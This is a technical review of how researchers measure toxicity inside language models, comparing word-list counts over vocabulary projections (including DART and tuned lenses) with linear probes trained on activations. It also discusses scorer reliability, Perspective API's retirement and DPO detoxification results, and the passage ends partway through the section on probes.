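# Measuring toxicity inside language models: word lists and trained classifiers

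## What is measured, and where in the model

Language models trained on web pages sometimes produce insults, slurs, threats or sexual abuse. Most research on the problem scores the finished text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, also want to know which parts of a model represent toxic language and which parts cause it. They use two kinds of measure. In the first, they work out which words a part of the model makes more likely and count how many of those words appear on a list of toxic terms. In the second, they record the model's internal activations on comments that human raters have labelled, and train a classifier to predict the label from the activations. Word-counting methods are often called "dictionary-based", where "dictionary" means the word list. They are unrelated to dictionary learning, in which researchers train a second network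 (a sparse autoencoder) to break activations down into many rarely active directions.

### What counts as toxic

Most of the field takes its definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that makes tools for moderating online discussion. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) adopted this definition for a widely used set of test prompts. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) shortened it to text that is very likely to make people leave a discussion.

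The definition of toxicity that papers quote from Jigsaw requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that raters labeling Jigsaw's training data could mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. A classifier trained on these labels learns something closer to "rude or off-putting" than to the quoted definition. They also cite evidence against the idea that toxic comments drive people away. When researchers removed toxic posts from social media feeds, users spent less time there.

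The toxicity label also covers different kinds of content. According to TensorFlow's catalogue, the data from Jigsaw's Toxic Comment Classification Challenge have a general toxicity label and five subtypes: severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack. Each label is 1 if most annotators assigned it and 0 otherwise. Civil Comments, a later Jigsaw dataset, has a seventh label for sexually explicit text, according to its Hugging Face page.

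Waldis and colleagues compared six such attributes on about 22,000 prompts, using scores from Jigsaw's automatic classifier, Perspective API. General toxicity, profanity and insult rose and fell together. Threat, identity attack and sexual content correlated only weakly with the other attributes. They also scored each word separately and subtracted the whole prompt's score from the score of its most toxic word. A positive difference means that the toxicity comes from a single word. The average difference was positive for general toxicity, profanity and sexual content, and near zero or negative for insult, identity attack and threat. One of their threat examples begins "If you want to kill", which contains no swearwords. Their example of sexually explicit text, a remark about tight "butt muscles", would make few people leave a discussion. A word list would probably do much better on profanity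 than on threats, and an average over all toxic comments can hide the difference.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the design behind current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model used in much of this research, *d* is 1,024 and there are 24 layers.

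Each layer makes two additions. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Leaving out bias terms and normalisation, a layer computes:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The MLP consists of neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2 medium and so 98,304 in the whole model. Neuron *i* has a key vector **k**ᵢ and a value vector **v**ᵢ, each with *d* entries. The dot product of the key vector with the residual stream passes through a nonlinear function σ, and the result is the neuron's activation *m*ᵢ. The neuron then adds its value vector to the residual stream, multiplied by that activation. Summed over all neurons, the output of the layer is:

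MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ **v**ᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(**k**ᵢ · x)

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used this equation to search GPT-2 medium for toxic neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) writes the gated layers of the newer models Llama, Gemma and Mistral as the same sum, with a different formula for the activation. In all of these models, the value vector is fixed after training, and only the activation depends on the text. When the activation is negative, the neuron pushes the residual stream away from its value vector.

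After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row **u**_w for each token *w* in the vocabulary. The products become the probabilities of the next token. Because each neuron's contribution is a plain addition, a researcher can also multiply a single value vector by the unembedding matrix. The effect of one neuron on the probability of token *w* then separates out as a factor:

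p(w | x + mᵢ**v**ᵢ) ∝ exp(**u**_w · x) × exp(mᵢ **u**_w · **v**ᵢ)

When the activation is positive, the tokens with the largest **u**_w · **v**ᵢ gain the most. This procedure is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens, and researchers also apply it to the residual stream at intermediate layers. For one neuron in layer 19 of GPT-2 medium, Lee and colleagues found sh\*t, cr\*p, f\*ck, "garbage" and "trash" among the top tokens. The calculation treats the value vector as if it went straight to the output, so it leaves out anything later layers do in response.

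The word-counting measure counts the tokens in such rankings that appear on a list of toxic tokens. The classifier is usually a linear probe, which predicts toxicity from the dot product of the activations and a weight vector called the probe direction. Lee and colleagues trained their probe on the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all tokens in a comment.

### Four quantities under one name

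Papers use "toxicity" for at least four quantities. Input toxicity is the toxicity of the text the model reads. Encoded toxicity is the information about toxicity that a classifier can recover from a hidden state, meaning the residual stream at some layer. Promoted toxicity is a property of a model component and depends on which tokens that component makes more likely. Output toxicity is the toxicity of the text the model generates.

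The toxicity of a prompt can differ widely from that of the model's continuation. Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue each prompt 25 times, and for 48% of the non-toxic prompts at least one continuation was toxic. Anyone who reports that a layer "encodes toxicity" needs to specify which text they mean, because a hidden state can hold information about either. Waldis and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of the prompt in six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes' predictions had correlations of up to 0.83 with the toxicity of the prompt and up to 0.67 with the toxicity of the most toxic continuation.

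Promoted and output toxicity come apart most clearly after fine-tuning with DPO (direct preference optimization). DPO uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt *x*, one preferred (y₊) and one rejected (y₋). The model under training, π, starts as a copy of a reference model, π_ref, whose weights stay frozen. For each pair the loss is:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)] )

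Here σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that sets the scale. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred text, relative to the reference model, more than it raises that of the rejected text. Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred text was GPT-2's ordinary continuation. To produce the rejected text, they used their own probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxicity during generation.

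After DPO, the average Perspective score of GPT-2 medium's output fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the value vectors barely changed. Each had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, so a count of toxic words among the tokens they promote would have been almost the same before and after.

### Datasets and scorers

The human labels in this research mostly come from Jigsaw's comment collections. The earliest came out of a project with the Wikimedia Foundation. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected over 100,000 labelled comments from English Wikipedia and trained a classifier to detect personal attacks. They reported that it did as well as the combined judgement of three crowd-workers. One of their metrics was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a measure scores a random toxic example above a random non-toxic one; 0.5 is chance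 and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is more informative than accuracy when toxic comments are rare. If 90% of comments are non-toxic, a classifier that labels every comment non-toxic has 90% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5. Civil Comments is much larger, with about 1.8 million training comments, and each label is the fraction of raters who judged the comment toxic, whereas the Wikipedia labels are only 0 or 1.

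RealToxicityPrompts is the standard set of prompts for measuring output toxicity. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective score range, and cut each sentence in half. A model continues the first half, the prompt, 25 times, and an external scorer (a separate classifier of finished text) rates each continuation. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used only the "challenge" subset, 1,199 prompts that lead language models to produce extremely toxic text, so their figures describe how models respond to such prompts rather than how they behave in ordinary use.

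Perspective API has been the usual scorer. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. Gehman and colleagues read this score as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half not, a mixture unlike any real collection of text. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean a 70% chance that a comment from an ordinary forum is toxic. To check the tool, three of Gehman's team judged 100 human-written documents and 100 GPT-2 texts themselves. Their agreement with Perspective was 88% on the human text (a correlation of 0.83) and 80% on the GPT-2 text (0.65). The samples are small, but agreement was lower on machine-written text, which is what interpretability studies need to score.

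Detoxify, which Yang and colleagues used, is the most common open alternative to Perspective. It was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it shares Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. According to its documentation, it marks profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 medium scored 0.545 on the challenge prompts before any intervention, while Lee and colleagues obtained 0.453 from Perspective. Differences in how the text was generated may account for part of the gap. Either way, absolute scores from the two papers are not comparable.

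Jigsaw will keep Perspective API running until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026, and it offers no help with migration.

Old scores had become unreliable well before the announcement, because Jigsaw did not always tell users when it retrained the model. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. They also rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark of language models. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd (the least toxic model ranks first). For a detoxification method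 only a few months old, expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. Anyone who compared a new method with published baselines could have mistaken an update of the scorer for an improvement in the model.

Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all texts together and to record the date. After 2026 nobody will be able to rescore texts with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which can still serve as a reference for existing data. These scores don't cover new text generated by a modified model, so experiments that produce such text will need human raters or a fixed version of an open classifier.

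### What a valid measure requires

Any measure of toxicity inside a model must track human judgement, must not track something that merely accompanies toxicity, and must support whatever causal claim the researcher draws from it.

People disagree about what is toxic. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, gave the same comments to three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people in neither group. The raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on their identity-related labels, and a majority vote conceals such differences. Many studies also check their measures only against another classifier. Yang and colleagues trained their probes on Jigsaw comments and scored the generated text with Detoxify, which was also trained on Jigsaw data. Agreement between the two is weak evidence that the probes match human judgement, since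 both would repeat any mistake in the shared labels.

Swearwords, dialect and the names of identity groups are the features most likely to be mistaken for toxicity. In an early test of Perspective, Jigsaw's own researchers found that it gave "I am a gay man" a toxic score. The natural control for a probe is a lexical baseline, a classifier that uses only the words of the comment. If the baseline predicts the labels as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary.

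Researchers can claim that toxicity is recoverable from layer 10 without experimenting on the model's behaviour. If they claim that certain neurons make the model toxic, they have to change those neurons and look at the output, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and a neuron that promotes slurs may stay inactive on the prompts tested. The usual experiments are activation patching, which replaces chosen activations with those from another run or another model, and steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the residual stream during generation. Both rely on an external scorer to rate the output, so the scorer's errors carry over into the causal claim. A damaged model that produces gibberish may also score low on toxicity, so Lee and colleagues measured how well the altered GPT-2 still predicted Wikipedia text. Subtracting the probe direction cut the toxicity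 score from 0.453 to 0.245, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.7 to 23.56.

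## Counting toxic words in what a component promotes

The word-counting measure gives one number for one component of a model, usually an attention head or an MLP neuron. It takes five steps:

1. Compile a list of toxic words and find the matching tokens in the model's vocabulary.
2. Choose a vector to examine. It can be a fixed weight vector, such as a neuron's value vector, or the activation that a component produces on a particular text.
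3. Decode the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Turn these scores into one number, for example by counting the listed tokens among the 50 with the highest scores.
5. If the vector is an activation, repeat steps 3 and 4 on many prompts and average the results.

A neuron's weights are the same for every text, so a researcher can score all the neurons in a model without running it on any prompts. Davies (2025), in *Decoding specialised feature neurons in LLMs with the final projection layer*, decoded the up-projection neurons of Llama 3.1 8B this way in less than 15 minutes. Up-projection weights help set a neuron's activation, so the tokens decoded from them describe what the neuron responds to. To learn which tokens a neuron promotes, a researcher has to decode its value vector. Neither kind of vector shows how often the neuron is active.

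An attention head's output mixes information from earlier tokens, and the mixture changes with the text, so the head has no single vector to decode. Researchers usually decode its activations on real prompts instead, and the score depends on the prompts they choose.

### Choosing the words

In *Mind Your Manners* (2024), Pettyjohn, Hudson and colleagues applied the measure to attention heads under the name DART (Degenerate Attention Response Tracking). They merged two public lists, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words" (LDNOOBW) and the Orthrus Toxic Dictionary. Their conference abstract doesn't give the size of either list or the merged one, which matters because a longer list produces more hits from the same vector.

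The two lists seem to differ in content. LDNOOBW, judging by its title, is a list of obscene words. But Pettyjohn and colleagues illustrate their merged dictionary with "ignoramus", "foolish", "obnoxious" and "lazy". None of these is obscene, so they probably come from the Orthrus list. A count based on the merged dictionary includes a good deal of ordinary disapproval as well as profanity, and "lazy" adds as much to it as a slur does. Separate counts for swearwords, slurs and mild insults would show which of them a head promotes.

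*Head Pursuit* (2025) describes a way to work without a complete list of toxic words. The researchers had one language model, Llama 3.1, pick out the toxic words in responses written by another, Mistral. They used some of these words to choose attention heads in Mistral and held back the rest. When they reversed the sign of the chosen heads' activations, the held-back words also became rarer, so the choice of heads was not specific to the words used to make it.

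Even a good list covers only part of what people call toxic. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) stopped GPT-2 from generating any word on a banned list, as a baseline for another method, then scored its continuations of challenge prompts with Perspective API. The share of toxic continuations fell only from 58.5% to 46.9%. Profanity fell from 52.5% to 32.3%, while threats barely changed, from 16.4% to 16.3%. GPT-2 may have replaced some banned words with insults that were not on the list, and a threat often needs no offensive word. Pettyjohn and his co-authors acknowledge in a later paper that DART has the same limitation, since it favours explicitly worded toxicity.

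### Matching words to tokens

A single word on a list can correspond to several tokens in a model's vocabulary. Most tokenizers distinguish upper from lower case and attach the space before a word to the word. "Idiot", "idiot" and "idiot" with a leading space can therefore be three tokens, each with its own unembedding row. The version with the space is usually the important one in running text, since most words follow a space. A researcher who looks up only the bare lower-case form will miss it.

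The same feature can also inflate a count. *Attention Lens* (Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues, 2023) lists the top 50 tokens decoded from one head of GPT-2 Small on a prompt containing the word "Nazi". "German", "Germany", "Nazi" and the fragment "Naz" each appear twice, presumably with and without a leading space. If these four strings were on a toxic word list, they would count as eight hits. Merging the variants of each word before counting prevents this.

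Words that the tokenizer splits are harder to count. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens cover common words but not rare slurs, misspellings or phrases. For example, it probably splits "ignoramus". Vocabulary projection scores only individual tokens, so a split word can never appear in the top 50. The count is therefore biased towards the most common swearwords and insults.

One remedy is to match the first piece of each split word, but this creates errors because the same piece often begins harmless words. The fragment "Aust", which also appears in Sakarvadia and colleagues' output, could begin "Austria", "Australian" or "Austen". It is safer to keep only words that exist as single tokens in at least one variant and to report how many entries this removes.

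A researcher has to match the words to tokens again for every model. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so its toxic-token list will differ from GPT-2's even if both start from the same words. The top 50 tokens make up 0.10% of GPT-2's vocabulary but only 0.04% of Llama 3's, so raw counts from the two models are not comparable. In either model, some listed tokens will reach the top 50 of a random vector by chance.

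### Why a dot product measures promotion

Geva and colleagues explain why a neuron's value vector **v** can be read as a list of words. A neuron with activation *m* adds *m***v** to the residual stream, which changes the logit of token *w* (the number that softmax converts into a probability) by m s_w, where s_w = **u**_w · **v**.

Geva and colleagues call s_w the static score, because it depends only on the weights, and *m* the dynamic coefficient, because it changes with the text.

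They conclude that a token's probability rises when m s_w is positive and falls when it is negative. That is close, but it leaves out the effect of the other tokens. Probabilities must add up to 1, so each new probability is the exponential of the new logit divided by the sum of such exponentials over the vocabulary. If p(w) is the probability before the neuron's contribution and p′(w) the probability after it, then:

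p′(w) / p(w) = exp(m s_w) / Σₜ p(t) exp(m s_t)

The denominator is the average of exp(m s_t) over all tokens *t*, weighted by their original probabilities. Token *w* becomes more probable only if exp(m s_w) is above that average. Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.10 and a score of 1, a neutral word has a probability of 0.90 and a score of 3, and the activation is 1. The insult's probability falls to about 0.015, even though its score is positive.

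The neuron changes the log odds of *w* against *t* by exactly m(s_w − s_t), regardless of the other tokens in the vocabulary. A score of zero has no special meaning, because adding the same vector to every unembedding row would shift all the scores equally without changing any probability. A toxic token's score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other tokens. The derivation also ignores the normalisation that GPT-2 applies before unembedding, though Geva and colleagues report that their findings held in a check that included it.

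In a test of whether the top tokens mean anything, graduate students looked for patterns among the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each of 120 value vectors from GPT-2. A pattern had to cover at least four tokens. The students assigned 37% of the tokens to a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. For patterns of meaning, as opposed to grammar, the figures were 24.9% and 4%. Top tokens therefore carry some information, but people also find patterns in noise, and most of the tokens from the GPT-2 vectors fitted no pattern.

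Excluding stopwords and punctuation, the students found that only 11.8% of the top tokens in the combined output of a whole MLP layer belonged to a pattern, compared with 36.7% for single value vectors. A toxic-word count is therefore more likely to be informative for one neuron than for the layer that contains it.

### Early layers and trained lenses

Direct projection multiplies an internal vector by a matrix that the model uses only after its last layer. This can give misleading results in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes several causes of error in decoding the residual stream this way.

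Later layers add vectors to the residual stream, and the average of these vectors is far from zero. Direct projection leaves this average out, so the unembedding matrix receives an input unlike any it received in training. The model may also represent the same feature by different directions at different depths, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. In Pythia 12B, the patterns of correlation between dimensions were less similar in layers that were farther apart.

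These errors favour some tokens over others on every text. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's decoded probability over a large sample and compared these averages with those at the model's output. The difference, measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence, was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. It was 0.0068 bits between the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared. If the favoured tokens include listed words, an early layer will score high on any prompt.

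In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top decoded token was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. A swearword in the prompt could therefore produce a hit before the model has made any prediction.

The tuned lens corrects for these effects by translating each layer's residual stream before decoding it. For layer ℓ and residual stream *h*, the formula is:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

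The vector b_ℓ represents the average contribution of later layers, and the matrix A_ℓ converts the directions used at layer ℓ into those used at the final layer. Belrose and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained A_ℓ and b_ℓ to make the decoded distribution match the model's final one. The training needs no toxicity labels. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the resulting predictions were more accurate and less biased than those of direct projection. To decode one neuron instead of the whole residual stream, a researcher can drop b_ℓ, which doesn't depend on the neuron, and score token *w* by **u**_w · A_ℓ**v**.

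A lens trained on one model also works fairly well on fine-tuned versions of it. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and it did at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than a lens trained on Vicuna. Researchers can therefore use the same lens to compare a model before and after safety training, which rules out differences between lenses.

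The tuned lens reads the residual stream, where the contributions of all heads are already mixed. Sakarvadia and colleagues built Attention Lens to read heads one at a time. Each head gets its own trained matrix, which maps the head's output directly to a score for every token. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so they trained 144 lenses of about 38 million parameters each. Together the lenses have about 5.5 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as GPT-2 Small itself.

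Each lens learns to reproduce the model's final prediction from a single head's output, so the decoded words are the next tokens one can predict from that output. Direct projection instead estimates what a component adds to each token's logit, ignoring how later layers respond to it. For example, a head might only signal that the text is hostile, while later layers turn the signal into insults. Direct projection might show nothing offensive in that head's output, but a trained lens could still decode it as insults, because hostile text often continues with them.

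Sakarvadia and colleagues themselves suspect that matching the final prediction is the wrong objective for attention heads, and suggest training lenses to relate a head's output to the input text. They did not test quantitatively whether the decoded words reflect the head's causal role, leaving that to future work. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) add that lenses only provide observations of a model and cannot establish a mechanism on their own.

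### Turning a ranking into a score

DART counts the listed tokens among the top 50. Two other measures are just as easy to compute. Probability mass is the sum of the listed tokens' probabilities after applying the softmax function to the scores. The mean logit difference is the average score of the listed tokens minus the average score of all other tokens.

The rules can rank the same components differently. For example, a model might have three-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of five tokens, of which "idiot" and "garbage" are on the toxic-token list. Component A has the value vector (1, 1, 0) and component B has (4, −2, 1). Both have an activation of 1.

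| Token | On the list | Unembedding row | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | yes | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| garbage | yes | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −2 |
| table | no | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| river | no | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| Monday | no | (0, −1, 0) | −1 | 2 |

Each score is a dot product. For "idiot" and component B it is 1 × 4 + 0 × (−2) + 0 × 1 = 4. The three rules then give:

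| Rule | A | B | More toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed tokens in the top 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Probability mass on the list | 0.70 | 0.84 | B |
| Mean logit difference | 1.33 | 0.33 | A |

Component A slightly promotes both toxic words, while component B strongly promotes one and suppresses the other. Probability mass is higher for B because the softmax function gives most of the weight to the highest score. In the mean logit difference, the suppressed word cancels most of the promoted word's contribution.

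Probability mass also depends on the length of the vector. If B's activation is 0.5 instead of 1, its mass on the list falls to 0.61, below A's, while its count stays at 1. A researcher who looks only at weights doesn't know the activation, so probability mass is better suited to activations recorded on real text. The top-k count doesn't depend on length, but it doesn't measure how far a token is above the cutoff, and it leaves out a token in 51st place. The mean logit difference uses every score, but on a list of several hundred words, a component that strongly promotes a single slur will have a low average.

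All three rules give different results when the activation is negative. At an activation of −1, component B lowers "idiot" by 4 and raises "garbage" by 2, which makes "garbage" its top token. In the gated MLPs of newer models, activations can take either sign, so a count should cover both ends of the ranking. Some under-trained tokens also have very long unembedding rows, which give them large dot products with many vectors. Removing these tokens before ranking frees places in the top 50 for ordinary words.

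### DART: counting toxic words in attention heads

For DART, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 144 new lenses on GPT-2 Small, one for each head, using text from the BookCorpus collection of books. They then ran the model on 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts. For each prompt and head, they decoded the head's output, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many were in their merged dictionary.

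Pettyjohn and colleagues took their prompts from Wikipedia comments in Jigsaw's data. One toxic example on their poster is "be nice hello you deviant", and one non-toxic example is "Thanks for the support, folks." They illustrate the method with the prompt "I don't like you because you are". The tokens shown for layer 10 include "disliked", "basically", "kinda", "obnoxious" and "lazy", and DART flags the last two. Both would be insults if they completed the prompt. But the dictionary contains "lazy" regardless of context, so it would also count as a hit after "We spent a long, ...".

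The results appear as two heatmaps, one for toxic and one for non-toxic prompts. Each has a row for every layer and a column for every head, and the colour shows the average number of listed tokens in the top 50. The scale runs to about 12, so listed words made up roughly a quarter of the top tokens in the highest-scoring heads. Pettyjohn and colleagues therefore conclude in their poster that attention heads "are not completely toxic". They don't publish the numbers behind the maps or test the difference between them, so it is hard to say how much a head's count depends on the prompt. They then modified four heads: head 4 in layer 10, head 2 in layer 8, head 3 in layer 9 and head 3 in layer 11.

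In a later thesis, *Table manners at scale*, Pettyjohn (2025) introduces LoRA Lens, a version of Attention Lens with far fewer parameters that runs on Llama 3 8B. The Colorado School of Mines has embargoed the full text until November 11, 2026, so as of early October only the abstract is public. The abstract reports that some heads contribute disproportionately to toxic output but gives no figures.

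In the 2026 paper, Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated DART on GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B and reported more detailed numbers. They used 200 prompts, all toxic, and decoded each head's output at the last token of the prompt. They also compared direct projection with several trained lenses. The "full" lens in the table has a complete translation matrix, while the "compact" lenses have a restricted one with fewer parameters. Two versions of the compact lenses differ only in training, with one trained to match the model's whole output distribution and the other to match only its most probable tokens.

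| Model | Lens | Toxic tokens counted | Strongest head (layer, head) | Share of the top five heads | Later half of layers ÷ earlier half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | direct projection | 38,753 | 8, 2 | 29% | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 | compact, whole distribution | 23,858 | 8, 2 | 30% | 1.8 |
| GPT-2 | full | 13,586 | 11, 3 | 36% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | direct projection | 94,077 | 23, 24 | 16% | 1.9 |
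| Llama 3 8B | compact, whole distribution | 9,395 | 23, 24 | 35% | 167 |
| Llama 3 8B | compact, probable tokens | 24,641 | 23, 24 | 20% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | direct projection | 407,752 | 44, 4 | 3% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | compact, whole distribution | 29,699 | 44, 4 | 10% | 72 |

The strongest head is largely the same across lenses. In Llama 3 8B, head 24 of layer 23 ranked first with every lens, even when the team retrained the three trained lenses from different random starting points. In GPT-2, the top two heads in the table are among the four that the 2024 study modified. The studies share authors and a counting rule, so this is not an independent replication, but the lenses were new.

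The number of toxic words counted depends heavily on the lens. Across 144 heads and 200 prompts in GPT-2, direct projection gave an average of 1.3 listed tokens in each top 50, and the full lens gave 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, the totals differ by a factor of ten. The claim that toxic words come mainly from later layers is even less secure. Applied to the same Llama 3 8B activations, one compact lens gave 167 times as many hits in the later half of the layers as in the earlier half, and the other gave only 2.5 times as many.

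The ranking of the remaining heads also depends on the method used. Across all heads, the rank correlation between direct projection and the compact lens trained on the whole distribution was 0.73 in GPT-2, 0.12 in Llama 3 8B and 0.02 in Llama 3 70B. Most heads produce too few hits to rank reliably, and these heads account for much of the difference. Both methods still gave the same top five heads in the 70B model. DART can therefore help identify a few heads for closer study, but its counts are a poor measure of how much toxicity a head carries or how toxicity is spread across a model.

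### Neurons with several meanings

A word count is easiest to interpret when a component promotes one kind of word. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to or promote several unrelated things. If a neuron's value vector promotes insults, cooking terms and place names, the insults may all rank below the top 50, giving the neuron a score of zero. If insults do appear in the top 50, a researcher who labels the neuron toxic and removes it also removes its other functions.

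Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, developed a method called ROTATE to separate such mixtures. It works on the weights alone and needs no text. It relies on kurtosis, a statistic that measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. For the scores z that a vector gives to the whole vocabulary, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the usual definition is:

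Kurt(z) = average of (z_w − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A vector that gives very high scores to a few dozen related tokens and scores near the mean to the rest has a much higher kurtosis. Avrahamy and colleagues checked whether high kurtosis goes with having a single meaning by comparing neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B.

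ROTATE looks for directions close to a neuron's weight vector **w** that have high kurtosis. It multiplies **w** by a matrix that changes its direction but not its length, and adjusts the matrix to minimise:

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(**w**, **v**)

Here **v** is the new vector, z contains its scores for all tokens, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards a sharp peak in the token scores. The second penalises moving away from the original neuron, since otherwise the search could end at any peaked direction. Avrahamy and colleagues call the result a vocabulary channel. They then mask the tokens that contribute most to the peak and run the search again, so the next channel centres on different words. They repeat this 50 times for each weight vector.

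They tested the method on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For value vectors, they had the model put the vector's content into words and measured the share of generated tokens that were among a channel's top 50. Removing that channel from the vector cut this share by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel of the same neuron raised it by 14% to 24% on average, though the results varied widely between neurons. The channels therefore seem to be largely separate parts of what a neuron promotes.

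A simpler approach did no better than chance when Avrahamy and colleagues tried it on Gemma 2, in a test of which inputs activate a neuron. It takes the top tokens in the neuron's ordinary ranking as one group, masks them, and takes the next tokens as another group.

The work that split neurons into channels didn't study toxicity, but a researcher could apply the word count by decoding each channel and counting its listed tokens. This would flag a neuron with one channel full of slurs even if the neuron's overall top 50 tokens contained none. The count would need a stricter threshold, because checking fifty channels gives fifty opportunities for a chance match, and the search for channels favours directions in which a few tokens have extreme scores.

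## Training a classifier on activations

Unlike a word count, which depends on a list written in advance, a linear probe learns from labelled texts. It can therefore pick up threats and insults that contain no listed word, but also anything else that the toxic texts happen to share.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, describe a complete procedure. They wanted to detect toxicity in the replies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, in the version without safety training. They took these steps:

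1. Give the model toxic comments from Civil Comments, ask it to respond, and let it write up to 64 tokens.
2. Label each reply with a Detoxify classifier. A score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic.
3. Record the residual stream at every generated token and average it over the tokens. This gives one vector per layer for each reply.
4. Rescale each dimension to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then fit a logistic regression on 500 replies, separately for each layer.
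5. Keep the layer with the highest AUROC on validation data, which was layer 20.
6. Use 50 held-out replies to choose the score above which the probe labels a reply toxic.

### Choosing the texts and labels

The model had just generated the replies, so nobody had rated them, and Wehner and Fritz needed an automatic scorer. A scorer can label any amount of new text, but a probe trained on its labels also learns its mistakes, such as Detoxify's tendency to mark friendly swearing as toxic. Only a test on replies that people have rated can show whether such a probe matches people's ratings.

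Human labels avoid this problem, but most are for text that people wrote, such as Wikipedia comments. A probe trained on those comments may work less well on text from a model. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained their probes on TRuST, a dataset with human annotations. They then scored their modified models' output with a classifier from the TRuST project, so the probes and the scorer are not independent.

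The choice of text also determines whether a probe measures input or output toxicity. Lee and colleagues ran GPT-2 on finished comments, so their probe detects toxicity in the input. Wehner and Fritz recorded activations while the model was generating text. They used only toxic comments as prompts, which was a useful precaution. If some prompts had been harmless, a probe could have predicted many of the labels just by recognising the prompt, because attention carries information about the prompt to later positions.

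### From many tokens to one vector

A comment has one label but a separate vector for every token. Averaging the vectors is the most common way to combine them. Because a probe is linear, its score for the average is the same as the average of its scores for the individual tokens:

**w** · (1/T) Σₜ **h**ₜ + b = (1/T) Σₜ (**w** · **h**ₜ + b)

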